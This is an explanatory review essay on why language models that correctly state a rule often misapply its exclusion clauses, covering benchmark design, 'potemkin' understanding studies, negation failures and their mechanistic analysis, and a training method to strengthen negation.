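# Why language models that can state a rule fail to apply its exclusion clauses

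## What an exclusion clause is and how the failure is measured

An exclusion clause is the part of a rule that stops it from applying to a case that otherwise meets its conditions. Such clauses are common in diagnostic manuals, benefit statutes and insurance policies. For example, a psychiatrist should not diagnose depression if a drug explains the symptoms, and a policy that covers water damage may exclude floods. Anyone who applies such a rule has to be ready to withdraw a conclusion if they learn a fact that triggers the exclusion. Philosophers and logicians call this defeasible reasoning. Their standard example is concluding that an animal can fly because it is a bird, then withdrawing that conclusion on learning that it is a penguin.

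Language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples.

A language model can state a rule correctly, including its exclusion clause, and then decide a case as though the clause were absent. Stating a rule means reproducing or explaining it correctly on request, while applying it means reaching the outcome it gives in a particular case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for a broader version of the problem, in which a model writes out a correct procedure, even a correct algorithm, and then fails to carry it out. Exclusion clauses are convenient for studying this gap because changing a single fact can change the right answer.

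### A refund rule with three clauses

Suppose a shop gives a refund if the item came back within 30 days, unless it was a clearance item, except that faulty clearance items qualify. Three yes-or-no facts settle every case:

- I, the inclusion condition: the item came back within 30 days.
- E, the exclusion clause: it was a clearance item.
- O, the override, a further clause that cancels the exclusion: it was faulty.

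The shop owes a refund exactly when

I AND (NOT E OR O)

is true. The three facts can combine in eight ways.

| I: within 30 days | E: clearance | O: faulty | Full rule | Reader of I alone | Reader of I and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | refund | refund | refund |
| yes | no | yes | refund | refund | refund |
| yes | yes | no | no refund | refund (wrong) | no refund |
| yes | yes | yes | refund | refund | no refund (wrong) |
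| no | no | no | no refund | no refund | no refund |
| no | no | yes | no refund | no refund | no refund |
| no | yes | no | no refund | no refund | no refund |
| no | yes | yes | no refund | no refund | no refund |

A reader who applies only the first clause gets seven of the eight cases right. The one mistake is to pay out on a clearance item with nothing wrong with it. This is a missed exclusion, in which the exclusion clause holds but the reader does not apply it. A reader who applies the exclusion but overlooks the override also gets seven of eight right, but wrongly turns away a customer with a faulty clearance item. This is a false exclusion, in which the reader treats a case as excluded although the full rule does not exclude it. A false exclusion can also happen without an override, for example if the reader mistakes an ordinary discounted lamp for a clearance lamp. The two readers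 get the same score even though the first loses the shop money and the second denies a customer what they are owed.

The brackets in the formula show which clause the override applies to, which English often leaves unclear. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar policy, in which a shop gives refunds within 7 days, opened items are not refundable, and defective items still are. Those three sentences don't specify whether a defective item can be refunded on the tenth day. In the rule above, the override applies only to the clearance clause, so a late return fails whatever the item's condition. A rule like this, with two or more levels of "unless", is called an exception chain. Statutes contain harder ones, which *Confidently Wrong* (2026) imitates with an invented law.

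### Five steps from the text to the outcome

To get the clearance clause right in a real case, a model has to do five things:

1. Bring up the clause.
2. See that it may matter in this case.
3. Find the fact it depends on.
4. Evaluate it, which means judging whether that fact satisfies the clause.
5. Combine the result with the other clauses.

Finding the fact that triggers an exclusion can be harder than it looks. Suppose a customer writes, "I bought this lamp three weeks ago and I'd like my money back." The message says when the customer bought the lamp but not whether it was on clearance, which would rule out a refund. A model that approves the refund at once has assumed it wasn't, when it could have looked up the order or asked. Real cases are often like this, because people mention what seems relevant to them, and the fact behind an exclusion may not. Whoever writes a test therefore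 has to decide how a model should treat a missing fact. Otherwise, some of the test's "errors" are only disagreements about an unstated assumption.

Lawyers divide the work in a similar way. American law students learn to spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it and conclude. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tasks for language models, draws on this scheme and treats recalling a rule and applying one as different kinds of legal reasoning. The five steps divide application further because a wrong refund decision can start at any of them, and the remedy depends on which one. A model that never notices the clause might need a reminder, but a reminder would not help a model that notices it and then combines the clauses wrongly.

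There is some evidence that errors do occur all along this path. Yu and colleagues gave 11 models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both from 2026), a pool of 200 rules and 96 scenarios, each of which turned on five of the rules. In 72.2% of answers the model failed to cite at least one rule it needed. In 69.5% it mishandled an exception or a conflict between rules. Even among the answers that cited all five, 65.6% misapplied at least one. Rules with an added exception fared worst of the six types, at 34.6% correct, against 42.7% for rules with an added conflict. I would not lean hard on that difference, though, 

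because the score marks each rule right or wrong as a whole and cannot show that the exception was the part that failed. Yu and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes wherever they could. Those modes let a model write intermediate text before it answers, so the same models may well do better in ordinary use.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on prescribing rules. One rule lowers the dose of tramadol, a painkiller, for older adults whose creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) is below 30 millilitres per minute. In one test case the patient's clearance was 52, so the rule did not apply. Lingshu-32B, a medical model from 2025, failed only at the last step. It quoted the figure and identified "None of the above" as the correct option, but then answered "tramadol"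 on the general ground that the drug can build up when the kidneys work poorly. When a rule did not apply and the models answered wrongly, they mentioned the decisive fact 85.6% of the time. A mention is weak evidence that the fact affected the decision, but it rules out the simplest explanation, that the model overlooked the fact.

### Recalled and supplied rules

A rule can be recalled, meaning the model must remember it from training, or supplied, meaning its text is in the prompt. When a model misapplies a recalled rule, it may not know the exclusion clause, in which case the error is not a failure to apply a rule it can state. Supplying the text removes that possibility.

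It does not entirely prevent the model from relying on memory, since a model may know a different version of a familiar rule and answer from that. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Beyond Factual Knowledge* by making up rules that no one could have learned, such as one under which entering a forest sets you on fire.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) wrote 287 multiple-choice questions in Korean for *KLEAR* and gave them to eight models, with and without the relevant facts in the prompt. They count an error as a failure of application when the model invokes the right knowledge but misuses it, for example by misjudging a condition or an exception. With the facts supplied, every model except Aya Expanse 32B scored between 83.3 and 100% on questions where one rule applied. On questions where two or more rules competed to govern the same case, accuracy was between 62.7 and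 94.3%. Adding statements about how the facts relate, drawn from notes on matters such as which is the principle and which the exception, raised accuracy on these questions for all eight models, by 2.9 to 15.3 percentage points.

So knowledge was part of the trouble and not all of it. How much was left depended heavily on the model. On sets of questions that rest on the same knowledge, and with no facts supplied, the Korean model A.X K1 fell from 51.7% with one rule to 21.7% with competing rules, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on both. (Kim and colleagues kept only questions that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, got wrong, so all these figures probably run lower than an ordinary sample would give.)

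*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, could judge if all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt gave it a procedure: assume that they are, scan from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. This resembles applying an exclusion clause, where one fact overturns a default. The procedure improved the answers on short and moderate-length sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

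### Why overall accuracy hides the failure

If the full rule excludes 50 of 1,000 returns made within 30 days, a model that ignores exclusions approves all 1,000 and scores 95%, even though it gets every excluded case wrong. A model that catches all 50 but wrongly rejects 50 valid returns also scores 95%, as does a model that makes 50 mistakes at random. Overall accuracy therefore can't be used to distinguish these three models.

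Scoring the groups separately fixes this. The model that ignores exclusions gets 0% on the 50 excluded returns and 100% on the other 950. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) uses a single number for the same purpose, the disparity ratio, which is a group's share of the errors divided by its share of the data. The excluded returns account for 100% of the errors and 5% of the data, so their ratio is 20. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two shares were equal. The paper concerns two systems that inflect Japanese verbs. Both got about 98% right overall, and their errors clustered in a few rare verb classes.

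A high total may also reflect good handling of exceptions. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on professional duties such as confidentiality, and found that 95.9% of the recommended actions were appropriate. Because 80 of the 107 scenarios involved only the default rule, the models could have scored well overall while mishandling many exceptions. But the paper also counted missed exclusions ("under-triggering") and false exclusions ("over-triggering") separately, and found that both were infrequent, though missed exclusions were more common.

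### What a sound test needs

A test of this failure has to show that the model can state the rule, because otherwise it may be measuring ignorance of the rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and recommended directly testing any knowledge a task requires before scoring the task itself. If the model has to recall the rule, it should state the rule and decide the case in separate conversations. Once the model has stated the rule in a conversation, any case it decides there tests how it applies a supplied rule, not a recalled one.

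The cases should come in pairs that differ only in the excluding fact. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes the general method. Experts make a small edit to a test item, usually one that changes the right answer, and a model is counted as consistent only if it answers every version correctly. On ten existing datasets, the models of the time scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals. For a refund rule that excludes clearance items, a pair could be two letters about the same kind of lamp, identical except that one lamp came from the clearance shelf. A model that always grants the refund would answer half the letters correctly but would never get both letters in a pair right.

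Hou and colleagues built their prescribing cases this way. The 28 models they tested averaged 57.7% where the rule applied and 37.1% where the changed fact meant it didn't. They got both cases in a pair right only 20.0% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 48.3% of the time. Some pairs involve a true exception and others an inclusion condition that no longer holds (as in the tramadol case), so the result measures failures to withdraw a rule in general, not just failures to apply exclusion clauses.

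Gardner and colleagues point out that pairs can show that a model draws the line in the wrong place but cannot confirm that it draws the line in the right place, because no one can write out every nearby case. A letter that mentions the clearance shelf also gives the model the decisive fact, so the pair is a good test of whether the model can evaluate and combine clauses but a poor test of whether it would have asked about that fact unprompted.

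Testing for false exclusions requires separate cases that look excluded but are not. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi give an example from legal practice, where a solicitor may sometimes act without a client's current instructions. In one scenario, the client is unconscious in hospital, a filing is due today, and the right course is uncontroversial, so the solicitor should file. In another, the client has missed two calls and nothing is urgent, so the solicitor should keep trying. A model that has learned only that a solicitor may act when the client is unreachable will get the second scenario wrong.

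Scoring excluded cases separately also makes each sample smaller. If a model gets 40 of 50 excluded cases right, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 11 percentage points, which is larger than many reported differences between models. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The answer format can affect the result as much as the case does. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) describes engineering problems about beams, some with a flaw the model should reject. Under the original instructions, a model could reject the one bad quantity only by also withholding three valid answers, and Claude Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 flaws in October 2026. It rejected 10 when the instruction was reworded and 14 when each answer had a separate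 status. In five of the six cases it still accepted, its reply stated the violation. A refund test that allows only "refund" and "no refund" has the same defect, because the model can't ask whether the product was a clearance item.

Finally, people should take the same test. If experienced shop staff also pay out on clearance items, the rule may be badly worded or the cases may be unclear. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) adds that researchers should specify which people they compared the model with, and should not assume that a model solves a task the way people do. For example, a clerk and a model could get the same score even though the clerk forgot to check the label and the model read it and paid anyway.

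## Defining a concept correctly and misjudging examples of it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked models to define concepts and then use them. In one example, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It was then asked to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", and it chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

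Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only facades. Most of their concepts have no exclusion clause, so the study measures the general gap between stating a rule and applying it.

### Why a definition counts as evidence

Teachers accept a good definition as a sign of understanding because people tend to misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define a haiku wrongly and get every haiku wrong in the same way. A correct definition (5, 7, 5) rules out that mistake.

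Mancoridis and colleagues turn this into a formal argument. For a given concept, let X be the set of all relevant strings of text, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). Call the correct interpretation f\* and the set of interpretations that people might hold F_h. A keystone is a minimal set S of strings such that

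if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who gets everything in the keystone set S right must have the concept right. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets everything in S right but misjudges some other string. Let F_l be the set of interpretations that models might hold, and F_h the set that people might hold. Keystones are a valid test of models if F_l contains nothing outside F_h. If models can misread a concept in ways that people never do, a model might pass the test and still have the concept wrong.

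Suppose people misread the refund rule, I AND (NOT E OR O), in only two ways, by ignoring the clearance clause or by overlooking the override for faulty goods. Two of the eight cases then form a keystone. Anyone who ignores the clearance clause will misjudge a working clearance lamp returned on time, and anyone who overlooks the override will misjudge a faulty clearance lamp returned on time. A model that refunds anything faulty, however late it comes back, follows a different rule, (I AND NOT E) OR O. It judges both lamps correctly but wrongly refunds faulty items returned after 30 days, which make up two of the eight cases.

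People could easily make that mistake too, and then the keystone would need a third case. So whether a question works as a keystone depends on which mistakes people make. Mancoridis and colleagues did not list those mistakes for their concepts. They write that "we have faith" that a person who can clearly define a haiku has understood haikus.

### Thirty-two concepts and three tasks

The study covers 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The seven models, all from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2-VL 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model defined each concept, and Mancoridis and colleagues graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 211 (94.2%) correct. They limited the rest of their analysis to cases in which the model had defined the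 concept correctly.

In the classification task, the model had to decide whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The question named the concept without repeating the definition, so the model had to apply the rule from memory. Literature and game theory had ten examples per concept, five true and five false. The examples for psychological biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a particular bias, and the majority view became the right answer.

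For generation, the model had to produce an example that met extra constraints, such as writing about friendship using dialogue and the word "gravity", or building a payoff table for a game without repeating any number. For editing, it had to turn something into an instance of the concept or make it stop being one, for example by filling a gap in a haiku or adding a line to a Reddit post.

| Task | Answers scored | Reported failure rate | Doubled? | Share actually wrong |
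|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 2,030 | 0.55 | yes | about 28% |
| Generation | 224 | 0.40 | no | 40% |
| Editing | 791 | 0.40 | no | 40% |

The reported rates make classification look like the worst of the three tasks, although it had the lowest share of wrong answers. This is because someone who flips a coin gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. To put chance performance at 1, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on classification:

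reported rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The doubling is reasonable if a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses on the rest. Half of its guesses will be right by luck, so doubling the errors gives the share of questions on which it guessed.

One critic of the study halved all three columns, which gives 28%, 20% and 20%. That is a mistake, because the notes to both results tables mention doubling only for classification. The figures themselves point the same way. GPT-4o's failure rate for generating game theory examples is 0.78, or seven of its nine attempts, and halving that would give three and a half failures. (The overall classification rate appears as 0.44 in Mancoridis and colleagues' proceedings text, but the seven model rates above it average 0.55.)

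Still, the two 40% figures are weaker evidence than they look. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the editing figure mostly measures edits to payoff tables. In generation, a model that understands the concept can still fail the extra constraints. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game theory generation task on which it was scored, but it misclassified only 18% of the game theory examples. Since it could usually recognise the concepts, it probably had some grasp of them but struggled to build a table of numbers that met several conditions at once.

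Classification is the cleaner test, but the published scores do not show whether models accepted false examples or rejected true ones, because the tables break results down only by model, task and domain. Suppose half of the examples are false, as they were for literature and game theory. A model that got 27.5% of its answers wrong could have accepted 55% of the false examples, rejected 55% of the true ones, or made a mix of both mistakes.

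The same tables also do not separate errors on exclusion clauses from other errors. A slant rhyme, for example, is a pair of words with similar but not identical sounds. "Similar" is an inclusion condition, and "not identical" works much like an exclusion clause. A model might accept "time" and "lime" because it overlooked that clause, or reject "time" and "mine" because it misjudged how similar they sound. Both count as wrong answers about slant rhyme. Isolating the exclusion would require comparing the model's answers on perfect rhymes, which only the exclusion rules out, with its answers on pairs of words that do not sound alike at all.

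### How far the objections reach

The critic's most serious objection is that the study has no human baseline. To address the worry that their tasks may be too hard for people, Mancoridis and colleagues show selected mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept would not make. But selected mistakes can't show how often people would make mistakes on the full set. Three psychologists had judged every item on psychological biases, so the study could have reported how often each disagreed with the other two as a rough baseline for those items.

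Without a human baseline, the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't is an assumption. The finding that these models defined concepts correctly and then misjudged many examples does not depend on that assumption. A hospital or insurer needs that finding to judge whether a model will apply a rule, even if people make the same mistakes.

The critic also mocks the use of Reddit posts, an objection that has some force but applies to only part of the data. Whether a stranger's account of a quarrel shows "naive cynicism" is often debatable, and a label could rest on a two-to-one vote. On average, the seven models got about 35% of the answers about biases wrong, compared with 27% for literature and 21% for game theory. Yet when the models wrote their own examples of the same biases, experts rejected only about 16%, which suggests that the posts were hard to label. Still, leaving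 out the biases only lowers the overall classification error rate from about 28% to about 25%.

A third complaint is that people memorise definitions too. Students pass exams on material they cannot use, and clinicians sometimes know diagnostic criteria without applying them. If so, a correct definition does not show understanding even in people, and the formal argument is wrong to assume that it does.

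Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this, noting that a teacher might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before believing that the student understands it. So they simulated a stricter test, which required a correct definition plus up to four correct classifications. They then counted a model as understanding a concept if it got ten more questions right. This happened 19% of the time when the test required only the definition, and 40% of the time when it also required four correct classifications.

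If every question carried the same 27.5% risk of error, a model would answer ten in a row correctly only about 4% of the time (0.725 to the tenth power). The actual rate of 19% suggests that errors cluster by concept, with models grasping some concepts well and others hardly at all. It also means that an examiner learns more from a few worked cases than from a definition, though still not enough.

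Another reason to distrust definitions as a test applies to models in particular. For *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers asked models whether altered definitions were correct. All the models accepted the same 69 false definitions. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one other model rejected. One such definition described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, but left out the condition that the failure must be in the primary component. The researchers suggest that models with broad background knowledge fill in the missing words themselves. Such a model might recite a definition perfectly and still not notice that one of its conditions is missing.

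### Consistent mistakes and newer models

A model that misjudges examples might have a steady but mistaken idea of the concept, or it might have no steady idea at all. To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether they were true instances. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 2%, and for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, it was below 2%. (The published scores are twice as high, again because of the doubling.)

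DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself, but it misclassified about 24% of the examples in the main test. On the biases it never contradicted itself, yet it disagreed with the psychologists on 41% of the items. Either it had its own stable version of these concepts or the psychologists' labels were open to dispute, and the data don't show which. A model that always leaves out an exclusion clause would also be consistent, so asking it to check its own work would not reveal the error.

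*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) is the closest thing to a retest on newer models. It repeats this check but leaves out the definitions. It covers ten models, the newest of which date from late 2025 and include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model produced a valid or an invalid example of a concept and later judged it. Agreement averaged 0.89 for valid examples and 0.67 for invalid ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since the questions were yes-or-no, these scores mean the models agreed with themselves about 94.5% and 83.5% of the time.

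So the models were worse at recognising that something was not an instance, even though they had intended it not to be one. This is consistent with models tending to overlook reasons for withholding a label. But an invalid example can fail an ordinary inclusion condition, and sometimes the model may have produced a valid example by mistake. Scores on invalid examples also varied a lot between models. GPT-5 scored 0.91, while Mistral Large scored −0.44, which means that it usually accepted examples it had meant to be invalid.

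Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that the more consistent models were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. It is unclear whether 2026 models still define concepts correctly and then misclassify a quarter of the examples, so the 2025 failure rates may not describe current systems.

### Stating the right rule and misjudging its conditions

*KLEAR*, the Korean test from November 2026, shows more directly how application goes wrong because it includes counts of errors by type. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write out the knowledge behind each of a set of existing exam questions. GPT-5.5 then wrote new questions that needed the same knowledge but made it harder to see how that knowledge applied, and human annotators checked them.

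Three Korean models from 2026, K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open, gave 514 wrong answers in total when they had to rely on memory. GPT-5.4 sorted these errors into 13 types based on each model's reasoning. By far the most common type, with 288 errors (56%), was stating the correct rule but misjudging its scope, a condition or an exception. On the 7,340 original exam questions, most of which only required a fact, this type came second with 1,401 of 5,808 errors, behind misremembered facts with 2,425.

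One of these errors came on a question that asked for the name of a method used in fire investigation. An investigator hangs a piece of activated carbon above fire debris in a sealed container and later rinses the carbon with a solvent. The method is adsorption, because the carbon captures vapour on its surface. A.X K1 could define each method and identified the adsorption, but it answered "headspace method" because the vapour had collected in the space above the debris. When given the definitions of all the methods, it switched to solvent extraction, which is also wrong. It answered correctly only after it was told that the method depends on how the vapour is recovered, not where.

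The 56% figure partly reflects how the questions were written, because Kim and colleagues had instructed GPT-5.5 to base every wrong option on either a competing rule or a misjudged condition. They had also chosen nearly all the original questions from those that at least two of the same three models got wrong. The error type combines exceptions with scope and ordinary conditions, so we can't tell how many of the 288 were missed exclusions.

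Kim and colleagues gave K-EXAONE and Solar Open the relevant knowledge on 702 of the original questions and let them try again. The models corrected 75.9% and 78.9%, respectively, of the errors in which they had supposedly stated the right rule but misjudged its reach. It is odd that supplying the rule helped so much if they already had it. Some of the correction may be luck on a second attempt, and some of the rules the models stated may have been less complete than GPT-5.4 judged them to be. In either case, the counts overstate how clearly not knowing a rule can be distinguished from not applying it.

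### A supplied procedure that the model does not follow

Giving the model a full procedure removes most of that doubt. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Llama 3.1 70B had to judge whether every number in a sequence was positive. Its prompt included an instruction to switch to "false" at the first counterexample, but it still failed on long sequences. On shorter sequences, it did better with this procedure than with a prompt that only set the task.

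Answering "true" when the sequence contains a negative number resembles a missed exclusion, and answering "false" when every number is positive resembles a false exclusion. The reported measure, exact-match accuracy, combines the two. The exclusion is also unusually easy to evaluate, because anyone can see whether a number is negative. Longer sequences give the model more chances to make a mistake. A model that handles each number correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would process 10 numbers without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 100 numbers only about 37% of the time. So failure on long sequences does not by itself show that the model has misunderstood the procedure.

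The text gives accuracy figures for a related test on addition, but not for this one. The prompt contained a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit, and the model had to write down every intermediate state before giving the sum. Qwen3-32B, from 2025, got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. If it had made independent errors at a constant rate per digit, its accuracy would have fallen to about 48%, so the actual decline was only a little steeper. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 82% to zero, while the same calculation predicts about 25%.

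Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right but recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of them. When it added 55,900 and 40,560, it wrote a zero for every digit of the result, and its final recorded state would have given 100,000. It still gave the correct answer, 96,460, so it had evidently reached the sum some other way.

This is the reverse of the potemkin problem, since the model reaches the correct outcome without applying the rule. With the refund rule, for example, a model might write out the clearance clause, evaluate it wrongly and still refuse the refund because it has seen many similar cases. It would then probably fail on an unfamiliar case. The researchers switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so these accuracy figures are a poor guide to how current models perform with reasoning switched on.

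## Instructions and questions that contain "not"

Language models can miss even the smallest exclusion, a single "not". In 2020, Kassner and Schütze found that the language models of the time often failed to tell a negated sentence from the same sentence without the "not". In 2023, Truong and colleagues found that GPT-3 and similar models were also insensitive to negation, and that larger models did no better unless their developers had trained them to follow instructions, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026).

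### Repeating the answer that the question rules out

Newer models still make the mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions from six existing tests, covering facts, logical reasoning and images, and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each. For example, "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?" Any other city is a correct answer to the second question. They screened the pairs and dropped 17%, mostly because "never" had turned the question into one about time. This left 105,048 pairs.

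Eight models answered both versions separately. When a model got the original question right, it gave the same answer to the other version 37 to 71% of the time.

| Model | Original questions right | Same answer repeated under negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |
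| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |

(Llama and OLMo handle only text, so their averages leave out the two image tests.)

When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. So the models seldom misinterpreted what the question was about, and more often failed by repeating the original answer.

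Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, the opposite of what one would expect if having learned the answer helped a model avoid it. Models also tended to reuse certain replies to negated questions. A model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what isn't a given country's capital will tend to do well on Spain and badly on France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and test, models changed their original answer less often when it was also their usual reply to negated questions.

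Yoon and colleagues did not test people on these questions, which are odd enough that someone who received "What is not the capital of India?" in a message might assume a typing error and reply "New Delhi". The screening instructions said to keep grammatical questions even if they sounded unnatural, so some of the repeated answers may come from models treating the "not" as a typing error. But that would not easily explain why the failures depend on which answer a model favours.

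### How a "not" changes the answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers can use activation patching to find out what a component does: they replace its output with its output on a different prompt and see whether the answer changes.

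Yoon and colleagues used it mainly on Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 model, and on prompts where the model had successfully changed its answer. The "not" had little direct effect on the final token, where the answer forms. Early layers pass its influence to the words that set the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and middle layers pass it on from there. By then, the effect of negation on the model's internal state looks much the same across questions. Subtracting the average change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

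After that point, two things happen:

- **The original answer loses support.** Some attention heads normally read the word that identifies the answer, such as "Spain", and raise the score of "Madrid". Under negation they read it less. In successful cases, one of these heads cut the attention it gave to such words from 36.3% to 8.6%.
- **A favoured alternative gains on it.** Other heads raise the scores of a whole category, such as cities, and a small group of units in the feed-forward networks favours particular members of it, such as "Paris".

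The model favours similar candidates whatever the original answer was, so it does not reliably avoid the one answer that the question excludes. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts of human negation, in which people use the original meaning to work out what to exclude.

The same changes occur in failures but are weaker. The head just mentioned cut its attention only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Weak correction can account for some of the failures, but probably not most of them, because when the researchers strengthened the correction in 606 failed cases, the model still repeated its answer in 57.6% of them. The researchers also could not show, in any of the four models they examined, that the heads gave the original answer more support in failures than in successes.

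The pattern is also clearest in the Gemma models. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting the average change at the layer chosen for comparison left the share of original answers almost unchanged (19.6% before, 19.7% after), and in Qwen3.5 9B it raised the share only from 1.1% to 11.6%.

### Training a larger correction

The remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose is to train the model to make a bigger correction when it was more confident to begin with. They call it Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. For each pair of prompts, it takes the change in scores that negation already causes and enlarges it:

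target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores).

A β of 1 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. ALiT uses the smallest β at which some other token leads the original answer by as much as the original answer led before.

Suppose that "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and 8 and 7 on the negated one. The "not" moves both scores in the right direction, but "Madrid" still scores higher. "Madrid" led by 4 on the original question, so the target is for "Paris" to lead by 4. Multiplying the change by β gives "Madrid" a score of 10 − 2β and "Paris" 6 + β, and "Paris" leads by 4 when β is about 2.7. The model then trains towards scores of roughly 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris".

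Training on one of the two fact tests raised the share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6% on new questions from that test, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five tests. The model's average score on four standard benchmarks of general ability barely changed (78.0 to 77.7). Ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers changed about as many answers, but it did so by teaching the model a stock reply. On the test used for training, the most common answer in each category made up about 92% of the replies. Another standard method, which trains the model to prefer a sample alternative to the original answer, changed nearly every answer, but only about half of the new answers were the right kind of thing.

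ALiT helped least where the original answer was also the model's default reply. The share of changed answers rose from 34.2% to 40.2% in those cases and from 53.2% to 67.1% elsewhere. Only the direction of these results is safe to use, because no average of 40.2% and 67.1% could reach the overall rates of 96.6% and 85.0%. Every negated prompt in the benchmark contains a "not" that should change the answer. A model that had learned only to change its answer whenever a prompt contained "not" would therefore score well, but it would make a false exclusion by getting "What is the capital of Spain, not Portugal?" wrong.

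### Forbidding a word

A "not" can also forbid something. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 7 billion parameters, to answer in exactly one word and not to use a particular word. The forbidden word was always the natural answer. The 2,500 prompts included idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts ("The capital of France is ___"), everyday knowledge and some surreal sentences.

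The study's main idea is semantic pressure, written P0: the probability that the model would give the forbidden word if nobody had forbidden it. For a word X, it is

P0 = sum over spellings v of X of P(v | prompt) × P(the word ends | prompt, v).

The spellings cover upper and lower case, with and without a leading space. The second factor makes sure that "Paris" counts and "Parisian" doesn't.

Rana drew 16 answers to each prompt with the prohibition in place, 40,000 in all, and fitted a curve to the probability p that an answer contained the forbidden word:

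p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P0), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

At a pressure of 0.1, the bracket is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, and p is about 6%. At 0.9, it is −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466, and p is about 39%. The observed rates are similar, with the model breaking the rule in 5% of answers when pressure was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more.

On prompts where the model would otherwise have said the word at least 80% of the time, the prohibition reduced that to less than 50%. The curve closely fits the averages of the five pressure bands (R² of 0.93), but prompts with the same pressure differ widely, and a comparable measure for individual answers is only 0.165.

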